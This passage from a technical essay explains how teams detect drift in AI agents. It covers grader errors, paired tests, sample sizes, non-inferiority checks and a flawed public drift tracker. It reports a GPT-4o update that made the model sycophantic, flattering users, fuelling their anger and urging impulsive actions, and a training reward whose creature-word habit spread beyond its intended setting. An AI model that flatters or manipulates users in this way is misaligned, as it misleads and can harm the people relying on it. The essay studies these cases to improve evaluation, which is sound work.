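The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had trained the model for the Nerdy personality by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of answer that earn a higher reward score more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problems without them. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. OpenAI's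 explanation is that the habit spread from one setting to the other, and that the company then reinforced it by reusing its models' answers as training examples. It found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the goblin mentions.

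This account doesn't show that the answers had become less useful, and OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless, even charming. The count measured drift, but whether that drift affected quality is partly a matter of taste. The count also depended on someone noticing the word and asking for it to be counted. Still, it led OpenAI to a reward that was changing behaviour where nobody intended it to, and a more harmful habit could spread the same way.

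### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People can also sense a fault that no existing measurement covers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update despite a warning from testers. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not name sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and went ahead with the release. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release was complete.

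User ratings were a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same ratings as one of their measures. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on the ratings produces more flattery, which then scores as an improvement in a test based on them. OpenAI thinks the new reward probably contributed to the problem, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

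OpenAI concluded that the testers had noticed a problem its metrics did not measure. It has since promised to block launches on such qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and to test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt that an update was slightly off when nothing was wrong, so we can't tell from this case how reliable their impressions are. A vague complaint from several experienced testers is a good reason to look for the fault and build a measurement for it, which the team can also run on the earlier version's stored outputs.

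### What a grader misses

A test suite is a more objective grader than a thumbs-up, but it may cover only part of what makes work good. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR published a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes, and METR scored the agents relative to that rate, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the agents scored an average of 24.2 points lower than on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

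Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The study shows that an agent's code could get considerably worse without any change in its test score. The tests seemed to reject few valid changes. Of 27 issues where they had rejected an agent's change, maintainers found a valid change in only one. METR warns that the study does not show the agents were incapable of mergeable work, because they had only one attempt and could not respond to comments.

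A simple formula gives the effect of grader errors on a measured decline. Let θ be the true share of good outputs. The grader's *sensitivity* q₁ is the chance that it accepts a good output, and its *specificity* q₀ is the chance that it rejects a bad one. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share p that the grader accepts is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

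The last term is the same for both versions of the agent, so it cancels when one subtracts their pass rates:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Such a grader multiplies any change in the true share of correct answers by 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. If the true share falls from 60% to 50%, the grader's pass rate falls only from 66% to 60%. Detecting a six-point drop takes nearly three times as many tasks as detecting a ten-point one. Dividing the measured drop by 0.6, a correction that goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, recovers the true size, but it also divides the chance error by 0.6, so the decline is no easier to detect.

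The formula assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on both versions' outputs. Suppose the new agent in the example also writes its wrong answers more persuasively, and the grader now accepts 45% of them instead of 30%. Its pass rate is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 45% = 67.5%, so the score rises by 1.5 points while true quality falls by 10 points.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the factor for model graders on exam questions. On biology, the grader Mistral Large had a factor of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler applied the same correction to two models in such a case, the corrected scores favored the worse model with high confidence. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even when the agent and grader stay the same, the error rates can change if users start sending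 different requests. A team that corrects its scores therefore needs people to check a sample of each version's outputs.

The assumption may fail for METR's tests. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 changes pass the tests, 30 of those are mergeable, and none of the failing changes are. The tests then accept all 30 mergeable changes and reject 40 of the other 70, which gives a factor of 0.57. If the number of mergeable changes fell by ten, the formula would predict 5.7 fewer passes. But if the ten changes that were no longer mergeable still worked and were only messy, they would all still pass and the score would not change.

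No correction helps when a grader misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader that reported no defects in a batch of conversations from deployed agents, in which human reviewers confirmed 23. Asking the same grader again helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that a small Qwen grader was right on 46.3% of difficult comparisons with one vote and 48.2% with five. They also found that a much better grader, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. If a team always shows the old agent's answer first, this sensitivity to order can look like drift, so the order should be random.

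### When the grader changes

Replacing a model grader with a newer version can change scores a lot. Guo had several models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On the same 183 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than that of Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. Between two versions of Gemini, the drop was 53 points on 60 papers. Running the same version again changed the decision on at most 5 of about two dozen papers. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not help, as Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A team that replaced its grader in this way would conclude that its agent had become much worse, even if the agent had not changed.

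If the team has kept the old outputs and can still run the old grader, it can separate the two changes by having each grader score both sets of outputs. An invented example:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's outputs | 70% | 60% |
| New agent's outputs | 66% | 56% |

The pass rate fell 14 points, from 70% last year to 56% this year, but only 4 of those points are due to the agent. Its pass rate falls by 4 points within either column, where the grader is the same. The other 10 points come from the new grader, which is stricter on the same outputs, as either row shows.

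The two graders may disagree about the size of the decline. If the bottom right figure were 50%, the decline would be 4 points according to the old grader and 10 according to the new one. The new grader might be detecting faults that the old one missed, or it might be penalizing the new agent's style. To find out which, a person has to read the outputs on which the graders disagree.

Guo used this design on the reviews themselves. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each wrote critiques of 79 papers. Guo removed all scores and recommendations, then had each version rate both sets. The newer version wrote harsher critiques, which lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 points, but it was 14 points more generous than the older version when rating the same critique. On 22 of the papers, Guo also let the raters see the paper itself, and the newer version then became 14 points stricter on the same critiques.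 A team that checks its grader should therefore give it the same material as in normal use.

### Rescoring old answers

If the old grader is no longer available, the stored 70% and the new grader's scores of 60% and 56% are still enough to separate the two changes, though they cannot show whether the old grader would have measured a decline of the same size. Human examiners have long used this method. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks the performance of US school pupils over the years, using people to score their written answers. To check that standards have not shifted, NCES, the federal agency that runs NAEP, has current scorers re-mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment. In 2020, for instance, scorers re-marked reading answers from 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

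The check compares the two scores of each answer. If D is the average change in score over N answers and s is the standard deviation of the changes, then

t = D / (s/√N).

Under the procedure in NCES's *t statistics*, scorers stopped if t was above 1.5 or below −1.5, and resumed only when the trainer and the supervisor had a plan to fix the difference. With 500 answers, an average change of −0.05 points and a standard deviation of 0.6, t is −1.9 and scoring stops. This strict limit causes false alarms on about 15% of questions, but each one leads only to a discussion or some retraining.

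Because an average can hide individual changes, NCES also checks how often the old and new scores match exactly. For short questions, this rate should be within 8 points of the rate at which the earlier scorers agreed with one another. When the test itself changes too much, NCES stops comparing new results with old ones. It started a new scale for the 2011 writing test, which pupils took on computers for the first time.

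Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that both checks can go wrong when old answers are chosen for rescoring based on their original scores. Suppose 80% of an agent's outputs are good and a grader errs on 10% of outputs, whether good or bad. It passes 74% of them. A team then picks 50 outputs that passed and 50 that failed, and has the unchanged grader score them again. About 61 will now pass, instead of the original 50, because some of the failures were mistakes. The grader therefore seems 11 percentage points more lenient. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 74% and 26%, removes this error. Donoghue and colleagues caution that even then the usual rules for judging chance variation may not hold.

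*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adapts the method to model graders. A team sets aside a fixed group of outputs that people have scored, called *anchors*, and has the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. A change in the agent cannot affect these scores, so if they move, the grader has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader of a set of chatbot answers, average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 changed by between −0.008 and +0.072, depending on the criterion. A rise of 0.07 could cancel out a real decline of the same size. Li's monitor detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 simulated runs with 50 anchors and occasional rescoring, but in all 60 with 200 anchors and rescoring four times as often.

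### When a single correction fails

Measuring how much stricter a new grader is and adding that amount back to every score works only if the grader has shifted by about the same amount for good and bad outputs. Zhang and Yang compared successive versions of three model graders on several hundred research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, fairly evenly across the range. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. If a team had measured Gemma's shift on an agent's earlier, good work and the agent had since declined, the correction would have the wrong sign for much of the new work.

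The new version of the third grader, Mistral Small, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores could no longer register a decline. Someone who read a few of its reviews would probably have noticed nothing wrong, because it still wrote specific comments on each proposal and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader on a few dozen outputs of known quality, about 200 calls in all, before relying on it. If most scores are identical, the team should not use the grader. If the order of the outputs has changed by more than a rerun would explain, the team should rescore the old outputs or keep the old grader. A correction is enough only if the scores have moved together. The thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang chose after seeing some of their data. They then applied the rules to a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5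 and found that the scores needed a correction. On a larger set, the two graders disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 33% of cases before the correction and 19% after it.

Human graders may shift as well. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea both times. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. The AI system's ideas also seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared once the change in the repeated idea's rating was subtracted. Because each researcher had only one repeated idea, that correction is uncertain by about half a point either way, so the system may still have improved a little.

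Shifts in human scorers' standards can be small when the scorers are trained and regularly checked. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scorers of school essays became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others over the years, but that the total effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales that run into the hundreds. A team that uses people to grade its agent can run the same kind of check by mixing a few dozen old outputs, unlabelled, into every new batch.

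## Testing whether two versions differ

Once a team has tasks and a grader, the simplest test for drift is to compare the two versions' pass rates. Suppose the old version of an agent passes 180 of 300 tasks, or 60%, and the new version passes 165 of the same 300, or 55%. The team needs to know how likely an unchanged agent would be to produce a gap that large by chance.

### Two tests of the same five-point drop

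If two pass rates p₁ and p₂ come from separate sets of n₁ and n₂ tasks, their chance errors are independent, and the standard error of the difference combines them:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With the figures above, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/300 + 0.55 × 0.45/300) ≈ 0.040, or 4 percentage points, so the drop is 1.24 standard errors. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if nothing has changed. Here it is about 0.21, so an unchanged agent would show such a gap about one time in five. By convention, a difference is *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 0.05, which would require a gap of about 8 points here.

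This calculation ignores the fact that both versions attempted the same tasks. Suppose the team kept the result on each task:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Old version failed | 15 | 105 | 120 |
| Total | 165 | 135 | 300 |

On 255 tasks the versions had the same result, so those tasks don't favour either one. The other 45 results flipped. If the agent has not changed, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, published in 1947, asks whether the split is too uneven for that. With b losses and c gains,

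z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (30 − 15)/√45 ≈ 2.24,

which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The same drop is now significant.

The coin-toss assumption holds even though agents vary from run to run. If an unchanged agent passes a task with probability u, it has a u(1 − u) chance of passing the first time and failing the second, and the same chance of the reverse. Random variation therefore adds about as many gains as losses.

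The formula for z is an approximation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact coin-toss probabilities instead, which give a p-value of 0.036 here. It also counts only outcomes in the direction of a decline, which halves the p-value to 0.018. This is legitimate if the team decided before seeing the results to look only for declines. Choosing the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

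### Why pairing helps

Some tasks are easy for both versions and some are hard for both. When each version gets its own tasks, one of them may draw an easier set, and the unpaired formula has to allow for that. When both attempt the same tasks, neither can be luckier in this way. In symbols, if A and B are the two versions' scores on a task,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is positive when the versions tend to pass the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the resulting gain in precision "free", since it requires no extra runs.

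How much pairing helps depends on the number of flips. If the two versions' results were unrelated, pass rates of 60% and 55% would produce about 81 losses and 66 gains. McNemar's test would then give 15/√147 ≈ 1.24, the same as the unpaired test.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), about half what the unpaired formula gives. On 300 tasks, that implies about 73 flips, so a five-point drop would mean about 44 losses and 29 gains, with a p-value of 0.08. With only 45 flips, the example gives stronger evidence than a team should expect from two single runs, although two versions of one agent may be more alike than Wang's pairs were.

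Many results can flip without a drop in accuracy, so the number of flips alone does not show whether a model has declined. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, then ran it again in four ways that should not affect its answers: with the same command, with different server software, on one chip instead of eight, and on an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results flipped, with no significant drop in accuracy. They also tested compressed versions of the model. In one, 8.7% of results flipped without a loss of accuracy. In another, which compressed the model's working memory of the text, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.79 points (p < 0.0001).

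They also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger model on about 20,000 questions, but the evidence for it is weaker. The p-value was 0.025 when they pooled all the questions. They also ran two other tests, one that looks for the benchmark with the clearest drop and one that combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. They report a decline if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, though it was lower in their simulations. The extra tests are useful because a fault that affects only one kind of task may not show up in the pooled result.

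### Repeated attempts

An agent's score varies for two reasons, which Wang calls *prediction noise* and *data noise*. Prediction noise arises because the agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Data noise arises because another equally good set of tasks would have given a different result.

Which kind of noise matters depends on what the team wants to know. If it asks whether the agent has changed at all, only prediction noise can cause a false alarm, because an unchanged agent has the same chance of passing each task on both dates. If it asks whether the agent has become worse at this kind of work, data noise matters too, because an update might hurt the agent on most of these 300 tasks but help it on most other tasks of this kind.

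Repeated attempts reduce only the prediction noise. In Miller's notation, if x is the agent's chance of passing a task, σ² is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + σ²/K)/n.

If the tasks' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, attempting each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and attempting it four times cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

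Repetition helps more when the comparison is also paired, because pairing has already removed much of the data noise. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that passes half of them, an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem requires a difference of about 11 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

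Five attempts at each of 60 tasks are not equivalent to 300 tasks. *AgentRewind* (2026), which compares ways of running agents on 82 tasks, averages the attempts at each task and then pairs the averages. It notes that treating each attempt as a separate task makes a test too likely to find a significant difference.

Setting the temperature to zero leaves much of the variation in place and can also change the agent's behavior, so that a team tests a different agent from the one its customers use. Miller advises against it for that reason. When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the coding model DeepSWE-preview, its pass rate in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

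### Related tasks

Tasks often come in groups, such as several bugs from one program. An update that makes the agent worse at one task in a group may well make it worse at the others, so ten bugs from one program are weaker evidence about programs in general than ten bugs from ten programs.

Miller corrects for this with a *clustered* standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same 250 math problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

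For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the changes in score. Suppose the 300 tasks in the example come from 30 programs with ten tasks each, and score changes for tasks from the same program have a correlation of 0.2. Miller's formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 and the standard error by 1.67. The drop is now 1.34 standard errors instead of 2.24, and the p-value rises to 0.18.

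The earlier result still holds. If the runs were independent, an unchanged agent would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time, which is fair evidence that the agent changed. There is much less evidence that it would do worse on other programs. To learn more about that, the team should add new programs rather than more bugs from the same 30.

### How many tasks are enough

Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of tasks needed to detect a true drop δ with 80% power, when the test has a 5% false-alarm rate:

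n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² ≈ 7.85 V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference between the versions on one task. The table applies it to an agent that used to pass 60% of tasks.

| True drop | Separate tasks for each version | Same tasks, one attempt each | Same tasks, five attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 190 | 70 |
| 5 points | 1,530 | 755 | 270 |
| 2 points | 9,490 | 4,710 | 1,700 |

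Each figure is the approximate number of tasks per version, assuming the tasks are unrelated. The third column uses Wang's estimate of the variance, p(1 − p). The fourth assumes that the standard error from data noise is half that from prediction noise. Wang found it was typically less than half on MATH500, a set of math problems.

Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Attempting each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed but increases computing time. With one attempt per task, detecting a five-point drop takes 755 tasks per version. With five attempts per task, it takes 270 tasks but 1,350 attempts. Adding new tasks is therefore the better use of money if suitable ones are easy to find, but good agent tasks are often scarce.

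With 300 tasks and 15% of results flipping, as in the worked example, the power to detect a true five-point drop is about 61%. A team running that comparison would therefore miss a drop of that size about 39% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing tasks that rarely flip. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. The result never varied on 5,604 questions. Removing those questions nearly halved the set but kept 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. This works well for detecting slightly weaker reasoning, but it removes the easy tasks that a team needs for detecting harness bugs.

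These error rates apply to a single planned comparison. A team that repeats the test every day will eventually get a significant result even if the agent hasn't changed.

### How noisy agent tests are in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses repeatedly on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. They calculate that, at the median, detecting a two-point difference with 80% power takes nine full runs of each version, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Nine runs are 4,500 attempts, close to the 4,710 in the table. Their calculation covers only prediction noise, so it applies only to detecting a change on those 500 tasks, not on similar ones.

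The variation comes from tasks that the agent passes only some of the time. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would pass 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would pass more than a third of the tasks on some attempts and fail them on others.

For example, in one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B had to change a class in Django, a web framework. At temperature zero, its reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens, and then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched only the file it expected to need and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Neither harness compacted the agent's history, so the study did not measure how much variation compaction adds.

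Repeated runs cannot correct for a difference in the computers that run the two versions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the resources allowed to each attempt, across six settings. At the strictest setting, the server ended an attempt as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended memory. The agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than at the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

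Fewer crashes explain part of the increase. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts at the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. But the success rate hardly changed up to three times the recommendation, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. It then rose by almost 4 points when the limit was removed, while errors fell by only 1.6. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large statistics packages instead of writing a short program. Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found a smaller effect, a 1.54-point difference in success rate between the normal memory and five times as much.

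If a team moves its tests to smaller servers, an unchanged agent may lose several points on every run. Unlike random noise, this error doesn't average out over more tasks or attempts, which only make the false decline look more certain. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the test conditions are documented and matched. Its staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this. Alternating attempts by the old and new versions on the same servers would protect a comparison from both problems.

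Teams must also decide whether to count attempts that crash. *AgentRewind* excludes them, which is reasonable if the server caused the crash. But if a new version of an agent crashes because it has started using methods that exhaust memory, excluding those attempts would hide a real decline. Reporting the pass rate with and without crashed attempts shows whether excluding them changes the result.

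Wording varies between runs even more than success does. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models, GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and Llama 3.1 8B on a local computer. The prompts included requests for gardening advice, a haiku about rain and a translation. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave about seven different answers per 30 runs (24%) and Llama gave about three (9%). At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was different.

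Nicholson calls this variation "drift", but the models had not changed, so here it counts as run-to-run variation. A different answer to a repeated prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, and many of the differences may be harmless paraphrases. When Nicholson replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, the share of different answers at temperature zero rose to 57% and 27%, so a probe set should keep its prompts exactly the same.

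### Showing that quality held

After an update, a team often wants to reassure customers that the agent is as good as before. Finding no significant difference in a test doesn't establish this, because a small or noisy test will usually miss a real difference.

Suppose another update leaves the agent with 24 losses and 21 gains on 300 tasks. The pass rate has dropped by 1 point, with a p-value of 0.65. The standard error is 2.2 points. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from a gain of 2.7 points to a drop of 4.7. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a drop of more than 4 points.

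A *non-inferiority test* requires the team to decide in advance how large a drop, Δ, it would tolerate. Instead of assuming no difference, as the usual test does, it starts from the hypothesis that the true drop is at least Δ. The team may say that quality held only if it can reject that hypothesis. It can do so when the whole 90% confidence interval for the drop lies below Δ. If the agent had declined by exactly Δ, it would pass this check only about 5% of the time. In the example, the team could claim that the agent has lost less than 5 points, but not that it has lost less than 3.

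Medical researchers use such tests when a new treatment is cheaper or safer than the old one and only needs to be about as effective. The tests also suit a change to a cheaper model or setting, but they require many tasks. With a typical rate of flips and one attempt per task, an agent that has not declined at all needs about 590 tasks for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 3,700 with a 2-point margin.

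*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a more efficient way of controlling agents on 100 tasks, with a non-inferiority margin of 2 points. Its original rule checked only that the observed drop was no larger than the margin, which ignores chance error. With the model Kimi, there was no statistically significant decrease, but the confidence interval extended to a drop of 5 points, so the study did not establish non-inferiority.

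*Stateful CARS* (2026) set a margin of 10 points but had only 15 tasks, and in four of its six comparisons the interval was too wide to pass. Two comparisons used the same configuration of Claude Haiku, yet the new method changed the average reward by −0.133 in one and +0.133 in the other. Running the 15 tasks six times gave 90 pairs of results, which the study rightly treated as 15 groups.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a study using puzzles in Korean and English, found significant differences between the languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, within the study's margin of 10.

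*AgentAssay* (2026) passes a new version if the test shows no significant decline and had enough power to detect one of a specified size. Otherwise, it may call the result inconclusive. This is much better than passing every version with a non-significant result. But with 80% power, an agent that has declined by the specified amount can still pass up to 20% of the time, compared with 5% in the non-inferiority test.

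Even a non-inferiority test can pass a worse agent if the tasks or the grader cannot detect the decline. Medical researchers call this a lack of *assay sensitivity*. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists it, along with small samples, as a reason not to trust a test that finds no difference. If both versions pass 99% of a saturated probe set, the confidence interval will be narrow and the new version will seem safe. A team can guard against this by running a version it knows to be worse, such as the same agent with a smaller model, and checking that it scores lower.

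A slow decline can also go undetected because of the margin. If five updates each lower the score by 2 points and the margin is 3, each may pass when compared with the version before it, even though the agent has lost a total of 10 points. Also comparing each new version with one fixed early version would reveal the decline.

### Losses that an average conceals

An agent's average score can show no decline even when the new version fails at something a customer relied on. A *negative flip* is a task that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, measures these flips as a share of all tasks. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures them as a share of the tasks that the old version got right. In the worked example, the 30 losses give a rate of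 10% by the first definition and 16.7% by the second, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

Gains elsewhere may not make up for these losses. People learn which tasks they can give an agent without checking the result, and they do the others themselves or check them carefully. If the agent starts to fail at a trusted task, the error may therefore go unnoticed, while an improvement on a task that nobody gives it has no benefit until someone tries it.

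Counting negative flips from one run of each version gives a poor estimate of the harm, because many flips are due to chance. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) had GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answer 900 questions on academic knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions, 50 times each. They called a question reliably worse only if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant after correcting for testing many questions. When they shuffled the version labels at random, so that any difference was due to chance, this rule found essentially no changes.

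GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 at following instructions, but it did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%. In all six comparisons where the average rose, the newer version did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. Those shares are probably higher than most customers would see, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models neither always passed nor always failed.

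Some of the losses were in format rather than substance. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under a strict checker but only 0.04 under one that allowed small formatting differences. How much this matters depends on whether software or a person reads the answers, as it did in 2023 when formatting marks around code broke GPT-4's programs.

Xu and Wu also tested single runs by taking one answer per question from each version. Across all nine comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were on the 202 questions that had become reliably worse. The single runs therefore missed more than half of those questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar problem with small Llama and Qwen models. Comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of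 those that had not. The losses were also concentrated in particular subjects, physics for Llama and law for Qwen, although both models' average scores had risen.

Fifty attempts at every task would be too expensive for most agents. If the old version still runs, a team can instead rerun only the tasks that flipped from pass to fail, about ten more times on each version. It should count only the new attempts, because it chose these tasks for their bad results. It also needs a stricter threshold than 0.05, because 30 tests at that level could produce one or two false alarms. Retesting only the flipped tasks will miss losses that didn't show up in the first run, so the tasks customers depend on most should get repeated attempts from the start.

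## How errors in the baseline distort the verdict

A team that tests its agent every week usually measures the old version once and compares each new score with that baseline. If the baseline is wrong, it skews every later comparison in the same direction, however carefully the team measures the current agent. A public alarm about Claude Code in January 2026 shows how much the accuracy of the baseline can matter.

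### MarginLab's alarm

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the model makers, runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, and does the same with OpenAI's Codex. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab uses the ordinary command-line program instead of its own harness so that the score reflects what customers get. It combines the daily results into weekly and monthly pass rates. In late January, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over the past month's 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%, and labelled the drop statistically significant.

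If the baseline is exactly 58%, only the new score of 54% has chance error. Its standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/655) ≈ 1.9 points, so the drop is about 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.04. But if the 58% also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.58 × 0.42/655 + 0.54 × 0.46/655) ≈ 2.7 points. The same drop is then only 1.5 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.14, and is not significant.

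MarginLab's published thresholds leave no room for error in the baseline. For 50 runs, the tracker later required a change of 13.8 points, which matches the formula for an exact baseline and a pass rate near 55% (1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/50) ≈ 13.8 points). If the baseline also came from 50 runs, the threshold would rise to 19.5 points. The thresholds for 350 and 1,400 runs are 4.8 and 2.3 points, even lower than the 5.2 and 2.6 that the formula gives with an exact baseline.

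In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by the site frontpage, one commenter noticed from the graphs that the tracker seemed to draw a confidence interval around one score and check whether the other fell outside it. It should have calculated an interval for the difference between the scores. A large enough baseline would have made this error harmless, but for a four-point drop over 655 runs to be significant, the baseline would need about 6,500 runs. At 50 runs a day, that would take 130 days, and the model being tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had been out for only about two months.

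Cost is a large part of the difficulty. The tracker's developer wrote on Hacker News that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful, and that 50 runs would cost $100–150 at Anthropic's API prices, though MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription. At $2–3 a run, a baseline of 6,500 runs would cost $13,000–20,000. A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost at least $3,000 a day at those prices.

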